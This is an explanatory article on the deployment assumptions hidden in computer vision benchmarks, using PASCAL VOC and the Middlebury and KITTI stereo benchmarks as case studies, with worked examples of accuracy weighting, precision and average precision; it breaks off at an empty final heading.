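# Hidden deployment assumptions in computer vision benchmarks: label sets, sensors and controlled conditions

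## What a benchmark score assumes about deployment

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are and how far away they are. Researchers compare vision methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test data with correct answers and a scoring rule. Different laboratories can compare their results because they test their methods on the same images and score them by the same rule.

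Developers and buyers may also use the scores to predict how a system will perform in a car, a hospital or a warehouse. These predictions rely on deployment assumptions, which are conditions that hold throughout a benchmark by design and affect its score, but may not hold in use. If every photograph in a benchmark was taken in daytime, the prediction holds only for a system used in daytime.

### The parts of a benchmark

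MNIST, an early benchmark of handwritten digits, has all the parts of a benchmark in simple form. Each image is a small greyscale picture of one digit. The label set, the closed list of answers a benchmark allows, runs from 0 to 9. Each image comes with its ground truth, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. In general, annotators or a measuring instrument supply the ground truth. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of images on which a model's answer matches the ground truth. The organisers split the data so that developers fit a model to the training images and their answers, then measure it on separate test images, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) also count a public leaderboard as part of a benchmark, and they report that current methods score about 99.87% on MNIST.

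Larger benchmarks involve more debatable choices. ImageNet, which dominated image classification in the 2010s, has 1,000 classes in its challenge version and one label per photograph, although by one estimate about 20% of the photographs have several plausible labels. The challenge reduced this problem by allowing five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this rule can give odd results. A model that guesses the right breed of dog along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full marks, while a model that names three similar breeds and two objects from the street behind the dog gets none. Plain accuracy also treats all errors as equally serious. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that missing a pedestrian on the pavement counts as much as missing one crossing the road.

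### What a test score estimates

For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with ground truth $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is one minus this number. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over all the images that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify taking the measured error as an estimate of the expected one. The test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

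Testing on more images makes a benchmark score more precise, but only for the conditions those images show. A model that scores 95% on 10,000 independent images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so its expected accuracy on such images probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%. A million images would shrink that interval to less than a tenth of a point, but if they all show daytime streets, the model's accuracy at night remains unknown. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule that a fitted model will do well on the data it was fitted to, and that there is no good reason to expect the same on other data.

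Hutchinson and colleagues read 98 computer vision papers with model evaluations, from conferences held between 2019 and 2021. In 97 of them, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Results on other data appeared in 25 papers, in most cases as an addition. Same-distribution tests suit researchers who want to know whether one learning method beats another. Application developers inherit these tests, but they need to know how a particular model will behave among particular people and machines.

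### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, changes, but the correct label for a given image does not, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a model that learns to classify cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a drawn cat is still "cat", which is still in the model's label set.

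When new classes appear, a change many researchers call semantic shift, the model has no correct label for them. If its label set lacks "bicycle", every label it can give to a bicycle is wrong, and more photographs of the listed classes will not help. The model needs a longer list or some way to flag an object as unknown. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes, so a system can face both at once. For example, a robot that moves from an office to a farmyard at dusk encounters dimmer light as well as cows, which its label set may lack. A milder change affects only how often the listed classes occur, as when a wildlife camera moves to a valley with more deer and fewer foxes.

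### Accuracy as a weighted sum of conditions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, describe training and test data as mixtures of domains, for instance hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its own weight. The same device gives a formula for accuracy in use. Divide everything a system will meet into conditions $c$ that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Let $w_c$ be the share of images that occur under condition $c$, and $a_c$ the model's accuracy there. Then

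$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w_c\,a_c,\qquad \sum_c w_c=1.$$

A benchmark has its own weights $v_c$, set by whoever collected the images, and its score is $\sum_c v_c\,a_c$. Where $v_c=0$, the accuracy $a_c$ has no effect on the score.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of images by day and 60% by night. A daytime benchmark gives night a weight of zero and reports 95%. In a deployment where 30% of the images come from the night, expected accuracy is

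$$0.7\times 95\%+0.3\times 60\%=84.5\%.$$

The model has not changed, and the benchmark's measurement was correct. Including a few night images would have given little warning, because the model would still score 93.25% on a benchmark with 5% night images.

In practice, someone with only the daytime score wouldn't know that night accuracy is 60%. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, which puts accuracy in this deployment anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. An operator who requires 90% needs a night accuracy of at least 78.3%, and can't tell from the daytime score whether the model reaches it. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) defines benchmark evidence as complete for a decision only if every case that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. Here some cases lead to installing the model and others to rejecting it, so the operator needs to test it at night first.

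Measured gaps between conditions can be as wide as the invented one. Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa on a task of classifying land use from satellite images. A single worldwide figure would depend heavily on how many images came from each region. They instead judge models on this task by their accuracy in the worst region.

The formula assumes that accuracy within a condition is the same in the benchmark and in use. This is doubtful for a category as broad as "night", since a lit high street and an unlit lane may need separate entries. The weights also depend on which score is used, because accuracy averages over images, precision (the share of a model's detections that are correct) over detections, and recall (the share of real objects the model finds) over objects. For this reason, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite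 Imaging* (2026) warns against taking a plain mean of such conditional scores.

Weighting by frequency can also give too little weight to a rare condition in which errors do great harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that must cope with a wet floor at night in a crowded corridor with a wheelchair user present, a case that 100,000 daytime runs through empty corridors do not cover. It proposes a minimum number of independent trials for every safety-critical combination of conditions, so that plentiful easy trials cannot make up for missing hard ones.

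### Three groups of assumptions

Deployment assumptions fall into three groups.

Assumptions about the task and label set concern what counts as an answer. PASCAL VOC, an influential object recognition benchmark, has twenty classes, and a detector limited to them cannot correctly label a wheelchair.

A benchmark score assumes that images in deployment will be produced in the same way as the benchmark's images. The stereo benchmarks Middlebury and KITTI, which test distance estimation from two cameras, use particular camera rigs, and a robot with cheaper cameras set closer together would capture different images of the same street. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in super-resolution, the task of adding detail to a coarse image. Common benchmarks make their coarse images by shrinking sharp photographs in software, whereas a real coarse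 image lost its detail when the camera took it.

Assumptions about conditions cover the scene's light, weather, surfaces, location and clutter. A lane detector tested on dry roads may fail on a wet road that reflects headlights.

The groups of assumptions overlap in their effects. Darkness is a deployment condition, but a small sensor produces noisier images in the dark, so the performance loss from both together can exceed the sum of the losses from each. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), which covers language models in medicine, has the same problem. It expresses the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum with one term per assumption, but the size of each term depends on the order in which the assumptions fail. The paper therefore offers the sum only as a rough guide to which assumption to test first.

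### Can a benchmark be general?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that making a benchmark bigger cannot solve these problems. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything, but its rooms are arbitrary and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

ImageNet is Raji and colleagues' main example from vision. Its creators presented it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, and others came to treat progress on it as progress in seeing generally. Yet its classes, which range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", come from an English dictionary database made for another purpose. Its objects tend to be in the middle of the frame. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1%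 each from China and India. Careful annotation makes the collection expensive to extend, and Raji and colleagues argue that extending it would not make it general, because any dataset reflects somebody's selection for some purpose. They ask for benchmarks with concrete, well-scoped tasks.

A benchmark score is a weighted sum of accuracy under different conditions, so even a test set that contained every condition would need weights. The right weights for a taxi in Phoenix are wrong for a snowplough in Oslo, and no single score can be right for every user. Publishing accuracy for each condition would let users apply their own weights.

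The usual reply is that a limited benchmark is still useful for comparing methods, which Raji and colleagues do not deny, and there is good evidence for it. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could manage at the same scale, with 1,000 unrelated classes and noisy labels that no human had checked. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. Accuracies ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, against 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states outright that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of methods, and that absolute scores do not carry over to other settings.

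Model rankings from web photographs hold up less well on other kinds of images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks, including grading eye disease and identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. On four of the six, designs that came after VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no improvement, though changes to the training data still helped on the eye-disease task. Rankings can also change with the mix of conditions. A rival to the model in the earlier example might score 92% by day and 80% by night. It would rank second on the daytime benchmark, but with 30% night images it would score 88.4% against the first model's 84.5%, and it would lead wherever night made up more than about 13% of use. Benchmarks are therefore a sound way to compare methods, but choosing a model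 for a particular site means weighting its accuracy in each condition by how often that condition occurs there.

### How researchers test the assumptions

A benchmark's design documents, such as its annotation guidelines and camera specifications, show what its makers held fixed and sometimes why, but not how much accuracy drops when an assumption fails. In cross-dataset tests, researchers measure a drop by training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another. However, the two benchmarks usually differ in cameras, scenes and labelling habits at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

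Newly collected test sets help show which assumptions about deployment hold. Researchers can keep the label set and repeat the original collection procedure to check whether a score holds on a new sample, or they can deliberately change one condition. *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish in sonar recordings, focuses on whether a counting method works at rivers outside its training data, and compares results there with results at familiar rivers. A method that does well only at familiar rivers has failed to transfer, while poor results at both suggest weak signals or too little training data. Tests with objects outside the label set show whether a model flags them as unknown or gives them a listed label, though the result depends on which objects the testers choose.

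Adding fog or noise to images in software offers the tightest control, because the two versions of each image differ in nothing else. But these corruptions are less realistic, and Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand them and still fail when the dataset changes. Physical capture, with real lenses, light and weather, removes the doubt about whether simulated damage matches real damage, though expense tends to restrict it to a few devices and places.

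Robot trials show whether errors affect the task. In *ROSWORLD* (2026), five AI models each attempted 40 desktop-computer tasks. They succeeded in 185 of 200 attempts when they controlled the computer digitally, 49 when they used a robot arm with a probe, and 47 when they used a pair of robotic hands. Such totals combine errors in seeing with errors in reaching and pressing, and physical trials are usually too few to reveal rare failures.

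Investigations of systems in use can trace an actual failure to its causes in detail, but they are poor at showing how often failures happen. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is true of the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated vehicles. Some reports are incomplete, several may describe the same crash, and the counts come without the miles driven, so a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one because it drives more.

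## PASCAL VOC: what its classes, photographs and scoring rules took for granted

PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) was a yearly contest in recognising everyday objects in photographs. Mark Everingham and a few other researchers ran it from 2005 to 2012 with European Union funding. They described in detail how they chose the classes, found the photographs and scored the entries, and usually gave their reasons, so their papers are good evidence of what a VOC score depends on.

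### The contest from 2005 to 2012

Everingham, Zisserman and colleagues write in *The 2005 PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge* that they set up a harder contest because the best recognition methods did so well on the usual image collections that the scores no longer separated them. The first contest had four classes (motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people) and reused photographs from existing research collections. One test set came from the same pool as the training images, and the organisers expected it to be the easier of the two. They collected the other from Google Images, with more variation in size, pose and occlusion. From 2007 onwards, training and test images both came from Flickr, so the standard VOC score measures performance on images from the same source as the training set.

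The label set grew to ten classes in 2006 and to twenty in 2007, where it stayed. The twenty classes were person; bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep; aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike and train; and bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa and TV or monitor. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, the main account of the contest, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, explains the choice. Similar-looking pairs such as cats and dogs made the task harder, and chairs, which people define more by use than by looks, drew attention to objects that researchers had neglected. The classes were chosen for these research reasons, not for any particular application.

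In the classification task, a method had to predict whether an image contained at least one object of a given class. In detection, it had to draw a box around each such object, and in segmentation, introduced in 2007, assign a class to every pixel. Smaller contests involved locating people's heads, hands and feet and, from 2010, recognising actions such as phoning or riding a bike.

The organisers gradually restricted access to the test labels. In 2005 they released them, and some teams tried many settings on the test images and reported only the best result. In 2007 the organisers withheld the labels until the contest ended. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a 2014 retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports some evidence that researchers then tuned their methods to the published 2007 labels. From 2008 the organisers kept the test labels secret permanently and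 scored the entries themselves.

### Photographs from Flickr

For the 2007 contest, the organisers downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr using lists of keywords for each class. The lists included scenes as well as names, so that a search for "living room" would bring up chairs and sofas in their usual surroundings. When the organisers tried downloading photographs at random, they got mostly pictures of parties. Annotators looked at 44,269 of the photographs and kept 9,963.

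This procedure fixed how often each class appears. Sheep and buses were scarce, so towards the end the annotators threw out every photograph that lacked one of the rare classes. As a result even sheep, the rarest class, appear in about 2% of the test images. Everingham and colleagues point out that a web search engine would face much lower rates for some classes, which matters because precision depends on them. If $n_+$ images contain the class and $n_-$ do not, and a classifier flags a share $t$ of the former and a share $f$ of the latter, then

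$$\text{precision}=\frac{t\,n_+}{t\,n_+ + f\,n_-}.$$

Suppose a classifier flags half of the images that show sheep and 1% of those that don't. If 200 of 10,000 images show sheep, it flags 100 correctly and 98 wrongly, so its precision is about 50%. If only two show sheep, it flags one correctly and about 100 wrongly, so its precision is about 1%.

The same effect raises the scores of common classes. People appear in so many VOC images that a random classifier would have scored 43.4% on the person class in 2007, compared with 4.4% on bottles. In the retrospective, the organisers recalculated the 2012 results as if every class were equally common. The person class fell from second to thirteenth place out of twenty in classification, and from tenth to eighteenth in detection.

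The 2007 images also contain more Christmas trees and winter scenes than photographs taken throughout the year would, because Flickr listed recent pictures first and the organisers downloaded them in January. From 2008, the organisers added random dates to their searches.

Everingham and colleagues describe the photographs as very "unbiased", in the sense that nobody took them for recognition research. However, people still chose what to photograph. They like close-ups of their pets, for example, and tend to put the subject in the middle. One entry to the 2007 detection contest, intended as a baseline, shows how much this centring helps. It drew a single box in the centre of every image, covering 51% of the area, and used a whole-image classifier only to set the box's confidence. It came second of seven entries on cats and third of seven on trains, but scored zero on bottles, which are usually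 small and off to one side. Guessing the middle of the frame would be far less useful with a camera bolted to a robot, which records whatever is in front of it.

### Small and difficult objects

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, a 2008 slide deck by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, lists the dataset's known biases. One is that the organisers discarded images containing only many small objects, because such images are hard to annotate. In 2005 they had already dropped pictures of crowded bicycle racks because even a person could not tell where one bicycle ended and the next began. Cameras on cars and drones commonly record distant crowds at crossings or flocks on hillsides, but VOC scores leave out scenes that show nothing else.

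In 2005 the organisers removed images with objects that a person could not recognise in isolation, such as a blob identifiable as a car only because it was on a road. Later they kept such objects and labelled them "difficult", along with objects that were hard to recognise because of their size, the lighting, blur or heavy occlusion. Difficult objects did not count towards a method's score, whether it found them or missed them.

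The organisers wanted a test that was hard but not full of near-unrecognisable examples. They labelled these objects instead of deleting them, which left the data usable for better methods. This rule is sensible for comparing methods, but a car that is hard to recognise in a photograph still matters to a driver. Recall on VOC counts only the objects that one of the organisers judged reasonably recognisable, so recall among all the objects present may be lower.

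### Everything else as background

In the segmentation task, every pixel belongs to one of the twenty classes or to "background", apart from a thin unscored border around each object. A method therefore gets full marks for labelling a wheelchair, a kerb or a fallen tree as background, like the sky. In the detection task, a box around an unlisted object is a false positive, just like a box around a bare wall.

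VOC has classes for cars and buses but none for lorries. The five car-free images that leading 2007 classifiers most confidently took for cars all showed buses or lorries, a mistake the organisers found natural and rather pleasing. Yet the scoring rules lower a detector's precision for calling a lorry a car and don't penalise it for ignoring the lorry, even though the first error is much safer on a road. Open-set tests measure how often detectors give unlisted objects a listed label.

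The annotators also discarded photographs that contained none of the twenty classes. VOC therefore doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on footage from a security camera that watches an empty yard all night.

### Single images and unlimited time

VOC consists of still photographs. Everingham and colleagues suggested adding video, but the contest ended without it. A moving system records the same object in many frames, which can help because a pedestrian the detector misses in one frame may be easy to detect in the next. But a tracker may lose a person the detector finds only occasionally. A score on unrelated photographs does not show which effect is larger.

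The organisers also gave teams about three months to process the test images, so as not to penalise slow methods or groups with few computers. A detector that needed a minute per image could therefore win, even though it would be far too slow for automatic braking in a car.

### Boxes and average precision

Scoring detections requires a rule for how well a box must fit. VOC uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $B_p$ and the ground-truth box $B_{gt}$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

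$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area}(B_p\cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p\cup B_{gt})}.$$

A detection is correct if the IoU between the predicted box and the true box exceeds 0.5. A predicted box of exactly the right size just fails if it sits a third of its width too far to the left, because the two boxes share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds, giving an IoU of 0.5. If a method reports the same object five times, one detection counts as correct and four as false.

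The organisers set the threshold low because the right box around a person with outstretched arms is partly a matter of opinion. In their tests on cars in 2007, lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised average precision by about 7.5 points, while raising it above 0.5 made scores fall steeply, which means few of the boxes were accurate. A loose box is good enough for finding holiday pictures of cars, but a robot arm reaching for a bottle needs a more exact location.

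Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall in one number per class. The scorer ranks all detections of a class by confidence, works out precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Until 2009 the organisers approximated this area from eleven levels of recall, using at each level the best precision $p$ available at that recall or higher:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}\ \max_{\tilde r\ge r}\,p(\tilde r).$$

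From 2010 they used every point on the curve, because eleven levels were too coarse to tell weak methods apart.

As an example, suppose the test images contain four pedestrians, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 metres from the camera, and a detector returns five boxes:

| Rank | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian at 10 m | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Pedestrian at 20 m | 2/2 | 2/4 |
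| 3 | Lamp post | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | Pedestrian at 50 m | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Shadow | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Recall rises by a quarter at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the pedestrian at 5 metres, whom the detector missed, adds nothing. So

$$\text{AP}=\tfrac14\left(1+1+\tfrac34+0\right)=68.75\%.$$

The older eleven-level rule gives 68.2%. A rival detector that finds the pedestrian at 5 metres and misses the one at 50 also has an AP of 68.75% if its correct and false boxes have the same ranks. A car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, which leaves time to detect the distant pedestrian in a later frame, but it covers 5 metres in under 0.4 seconds. If an organiser had marked the pedestrian at 50 metres as difficult, the rival would have scored 91.7% with the same output.

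Everingham and colleagues chose a ranking measure, average precision (AP), because they had no information about how serious each kind of error would be. AP covers the whole trade-off between misses and false alarms, so they did not have to invent weights for the two. But the operator of an installed detector has to pick one confidence threshold, and AP does not give the error rates at that threshold. AP also depends only on the order of the detections. Halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged, so a high AP is no evidence that a detection with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of being right.

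### Where the entries failed

A single AP can hide large differences in performance across object sizes. In the retrospective, the organisers sorted the objects of each class by size and calculated a version of AP adjusted for class frequency. Oxford's 2012 entry scored 0.10 on the smallest tenth of aeroplanes and 0.79 on large ones, and 0.00 and 0.47 on the same groups of birds. Scores were often somewhat lower for the very largest objects, because the edge of the picture tends to cut them off. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of object sizes in Flickr photographs, and is likely to be lower for a system used mostly on distant objects.

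Many classifiers also relied on an object's surroundings. Everingham and colleagues found that the 2007 methods became much worse at recognising chairs when the test included only images in which chairs filled a large part of the frame. The images without chairs that they most confidently labelled "chair" were indoor scenes where one would expect chairs. In 2012, boats were among the easier classes to classify but among the hardest to locate, probably because water suggests that a boat is present but not where it is. Such cues are right often enough in Flickr photographs to raise the score, but they don't help a classifier recognise a boat on a trailer with no water around it.

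The organisers compared errors in the three best detection entries of 2009 and the three best of 2012. For a class with $N$ objects, they took each entry's $N$ most confident detections and sorted the wrong ones into four kinds: a badly placed box on the right object, a confusion with a similar class, a confusion with another listed class, and a box on background. Confusions between classes generally became rarer, while the share of detections on background rose. "Background" included unlabelled objects, so the analysis cannot distinguish a box on a lorry from a box on empty tarmac. Six entries are also too few to show why the share rose.

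A model can even score well using a cue that has nothing to do with the object. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues that models trained on VOC could recognise "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the image. If training and test photographs carry the same tag, using it raises the score just as recognising a horse would, even when the test labels are secret. The VOC organisers themselves thought the good results on horses in 2007 might come from the many pictures that one photographer had taken at a single riding event.

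To test whether scores held up on a different test set, the organisers also asked the 2007 teams to run their methods, without retraining, on the 2006 test images. All nine participating classification methods did worse, by 5.0 to 12.7 points of AP on the ten shared classes, though their ranking stayed much the same. The best reached 62.1%, against 74.5% for the best 2006 entry, which had been trained on 2006 images. Part of the 2006 set came from a Microsoft collection of large, well-lit, central objects, and the 2006 methods may have learned to rely on those traits. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros later compared VOC with datasets from other groups.

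### The organisers' case, and their own warning

VOC was much broader than earlier datasets, though narrow compared with a city street. Caltech-101, a popular earlier collection with 101 classes, has one object per image and little clutter, and its makers aligned the pictures by hand. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* adds that most objects within a class have the same size and orientation. In earlier datasets "person" had practically meant "pedestrian", whereas VOC shows people riding horses and sitting on buses. The paper introducing the KITTI driving benchmark later called VOC a "notable exception" to the simplistic datasets in the field. VOC was also difficult, with the best detection scores in 2007 ranging from 9.4% for boats to 43.2% for cars.

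Some researchers criticised VOC for controlling its images too little. In 2008, Pinto and colleagues argued for computer-generated images, in which the experimenter can vary pose or lighting and knows the correct answer exactly. Everingham and colleagues replied that natural photographs capture real-world correlations that artificial scenes would miss. That is a good reason to use photographs, but one of those correlations is between boats and water, and a test that preserves it cannot show whether a method would recognise a boat away from water.

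The strongest argument for VOC is that its fixed rules made progress measurable. All teams used the same scoring software, and annotators followed written guidelines and had their work checked. From 2009 the organisers added new images each year and kept the old ones, so they could compare four years of entries on the same 2009 test images. The best classification score rose for all twenty classes between 2009 and 2012. Common rules also made it possible to test whether differences between methods were statistically significant, and in 2007 those among the top six classification methods were not.

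In the retrospective, the organisers call a loss of diversity among methods the biggest risk of running such a contest. The safest way to do well was to improve slightly on last year's winner, and a new idea could lose for years before it matured. According to the 2008 slides, 17 classification methods in 2007 were "bags of words", which count small visual patterns and largely ignore where they are. The organisers suspected that paying so little attention to position was why several of these methods mistook birds on branches for bicycles. By 2012 only three organisations entered the segmentation contest. The organisers had tried new tasks and prizes for novelty. They advised their successors to publish several metrics and to give more weight to images that the previous year's entries got wrong. The next large improvement on VOC came from neural networks first trained on ImageNet.

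## Stereo benchmarks: what Middlebury and KITTI assumed about surfaces, cameras and scenes

Stereo matching estimates distances from two photographs taken side by side. A near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, so a program that finds the same point in both images can calculate its distance. Cars and robots use stereo cameras to locate obstacles. Stereo benchmarks have no object classes, so their deployment assumptions are mostly about surfaces, cameras and light. The two best-known benchmarks are Middlebury, which began in 2002 with photographs of posters in a laboratory, and KITTI, which followed in 2012 with images from a moving car.

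### From two images to a distance

The program first rectifies the images. Using the known positions and lens properties of the cameras, it warps both pictures so that every scene point lies on the same row in each. It then has to search only along that row. The horizontal offset between the point's two positions is its disparity $d$, in pixels. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart (the baseline) and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, the depth of the point is

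$$Z=\frac{f\,B}{d}.$$

To find the disparity, the program calculates a matching cost $C(x,y,d)$, which measures how much the left pixel at $(x,y)$ differs from the right pixel $d$ columns away. The simplest cost is the difference in brightness. Many pixels look alike, however, so the lowest cost is often in the wrong place, and the program needs a second rule, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar disparities. Scharstein and Szeliski, in *A Taxonomy and Evaluation of Dense Two-Frame Stereo Correspondence Algorithms*, the paper that introduced the Middlebury benchmark, write the two rules as one sum:

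$$E(d)=\sum_{(x,y)}C\big(x,y,d(x,y)\big)+\lambda\sum_{p,q\ \text{neighbours}}\rho\big(|d_p-d_q|\big).$$

The function $\rho$ grows with the difference between neighbouring disparities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness. Global methods look for the disparity map with the lowest total. Local methods add up the matching cost over a small window around each pixel and choose the disparity with the lowest sum, which treats everything in the window as equally far away.

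Each step relies on an assumption. Comparing brightness works for Lambertian surfaces, which look equally bright from every viewpoint. A highlight on a car bonnet moves as the viewpoint moves, so the best match may give the wrong depth. Both cameras must also use the same exposure so that they record a point with the same brightness. The smoothness rule suits walls and tables better than fences and bare branches. A local window works better on surfaces that face the camera than on a road that slopes away from it. Rectification requires accurate calibration, and if one camera is knocked, the matching point may no longer be on the expected row.

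### Posters in a laboratory

Scharstein and Szeliski photographed each of their own test scenes nine times, moving a digital camera sideways in equal steps with focus and exposure set by hand. The objects in these scenes were flat, typically posters or paintings, some with cut-out edges. The two researchers compared 20 methods on two of these scenes, along with a University of Tsukuba scene of a desk with a lamp and a statue's head, and an older greyscale pair showing two flat surfaces.

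Flat objects made accurate ground truth possible. The researchers outlined each flat piece by hand, and software calculated its movement between the images, which gave its disparities to a fraction of a pixel. But flat posters also made the scenes easier for stereo methods because they fit the smoothness rule, and using a single camera with fixed exposure helped further by removing most brightness differences. Scharstein and Szeliski acknowledged the limited complexity of their scenes and wrote that the best methods would soon need harder ones.

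The main score is the percentage of "bad" pixels, whose disparity is more than 1 pixel from the ground truth. Scharstein and Szeliski took the threshold from earlier studies. They left out occluded pixels, which only one camera can see, because most methods of the time did poorly on them.

Middlebury also required a disparity for every pixel, because view synthesis, which generates a picture from a new viewpoint, leaves holes wherever depth is missing. For a robot, a missing value can be more useful than a guess, because the robot can slow down or treat the area as an obstacle. KITTI later kept a similar rule and filled gaps in each method's output by interpolation before scoring. One method in KITTI's first comparison had estimated only 51% of the pixels, so its score partly measured the interpolation.

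The 2002 experiments showed that the best settings depend on the scene. The pair with two flat surfaces needed a smoothness weight $\lambda$ of around 500, while the Tsukuba desk, with many objects at different depths, needed between 20 and 200. A robot that moves between these kinds of scene has to use a compromise weight or adjust it as it goes. Graph cuts, the most accurate global technique, also took 10 to 30 minutes per image pair.

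### Middlebury's leaders on the road

Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012), set out to test vision methods under realistic driving conditions. They fitted a station wagon with two greyscale and two colour cameras, a laser scanner with a range of 100 metres, and a precise positioning system. The two cameras of each type were 54 cm apart. They drove around a mid-size city, in rural areas and on highways, and chose 194 image pairs for training and 195 for testing. The laser supplied the ground truth, and a pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels.

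Methods near the top of the Middlebury table did badly on these images. Cost-volume filtering, a local method that smooths the matching costs while keeping object edges sharp, had 2.7% bad pixels on Middlebury but averaged 19.96% on KITTI. In a talk, Geiger and colleagues showed one KITTI image on which it reached 46.3%. A graph-cut method that also ranked high on Middlebury came last of ten on KITTI, with 33.5%. The best method had 4.72%, and OpenCV's version of semi-global matching came third with 7.64%. Model rankings from ImageNet held on the very different images of ImageNot, but these stereo rankings changed when the scenes did.

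The two error rates use different thresholds, 1 pixel on Middlebury and 3 on KITTI, but these are about equally strict relative to the disparities in each benchmark. Scharstein (2015) gives the upper end of the disparity range as 16 to 60 pixels for the Middlebury scenes then in use and 70 to 150 for KITTI, so the threshold is roughly 2% to 6% of that value on Middlebury and 2% to 4% on KITTI. In absolute pixels, KITTI's threshold is more lenient, and by that measure the true gap would be even larger than the error rates show.

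Geiger and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the benchmarks' scenes. Middlebury's surfaces are Lambertian and richly textured, and most face the camera. KITTI has reflections, overexposed areas where the sensor saturates, steeply slanted roads and walls, and more possible disparities. Precise object edges help on Middlebury, whereas on KITTI methods must estimate depth across large areas with little texture. Consistent with this explanation, the best method got fewer than 1% of pixels wrong in its best scenes, which were natural and richly textured, and 21% wrong in an inner-city scene with an overexposed wall and a shiny motorhome.

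The comparison changed all these conditions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Geiger and colleagues also suspected that some methods had been tuned too closely to Middlebury's few images, which could have caused part of the drop even if the surfaces had been the same.

### What KITTI left out

Several of KITTI's assumptions came from how its laser works. One scan covers few of the pixels in an image, so the researchers combined eleven consecutive scans, which still gave ground truth for only about half the pixels. A moving car would be in a different place in each scan, and the 2012 stereo benchmark contains only static scenes. KITTI 2015 added moving cars.

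The researchers also deleted by hand "ambiguous" regions such as windows and fences from the ground truth. Laser measurements are unreliable there, so scoring those pixels could have penalised correct answers. But glass and thin repeated bars are also hard for stereo matching, and errors in the deleted regions don't affect a method's score.

To choose varied images, Geiger and colleagues sorted the recordings into 400 groups with similar patterns of depth and motion and took the image nearest the centre of each group. They then removed scenes with bad illumination, such as tunnels, which left 389 images. When the benchmark score is used to estimate accuracy in use, tunnels therefore have a weight of zero. The other weights don't match ordinary driving either, because a rare layout counts as much as one that a car sees for hours on a motorway.

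The ground truth depends partly on the methods it is used to evaluate. To align the laser scanner with the cameras, the researchers adjusted its estimated position so that its depths best fit both the output of the top stereo methods and a few points matched by hand. This adjustment can only shift or turn the whole scan, so it can't hide errors on individual objects, but it could slightly favour methods with the same overall bias as those used for the alignment.

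### What three pixels mean in metres

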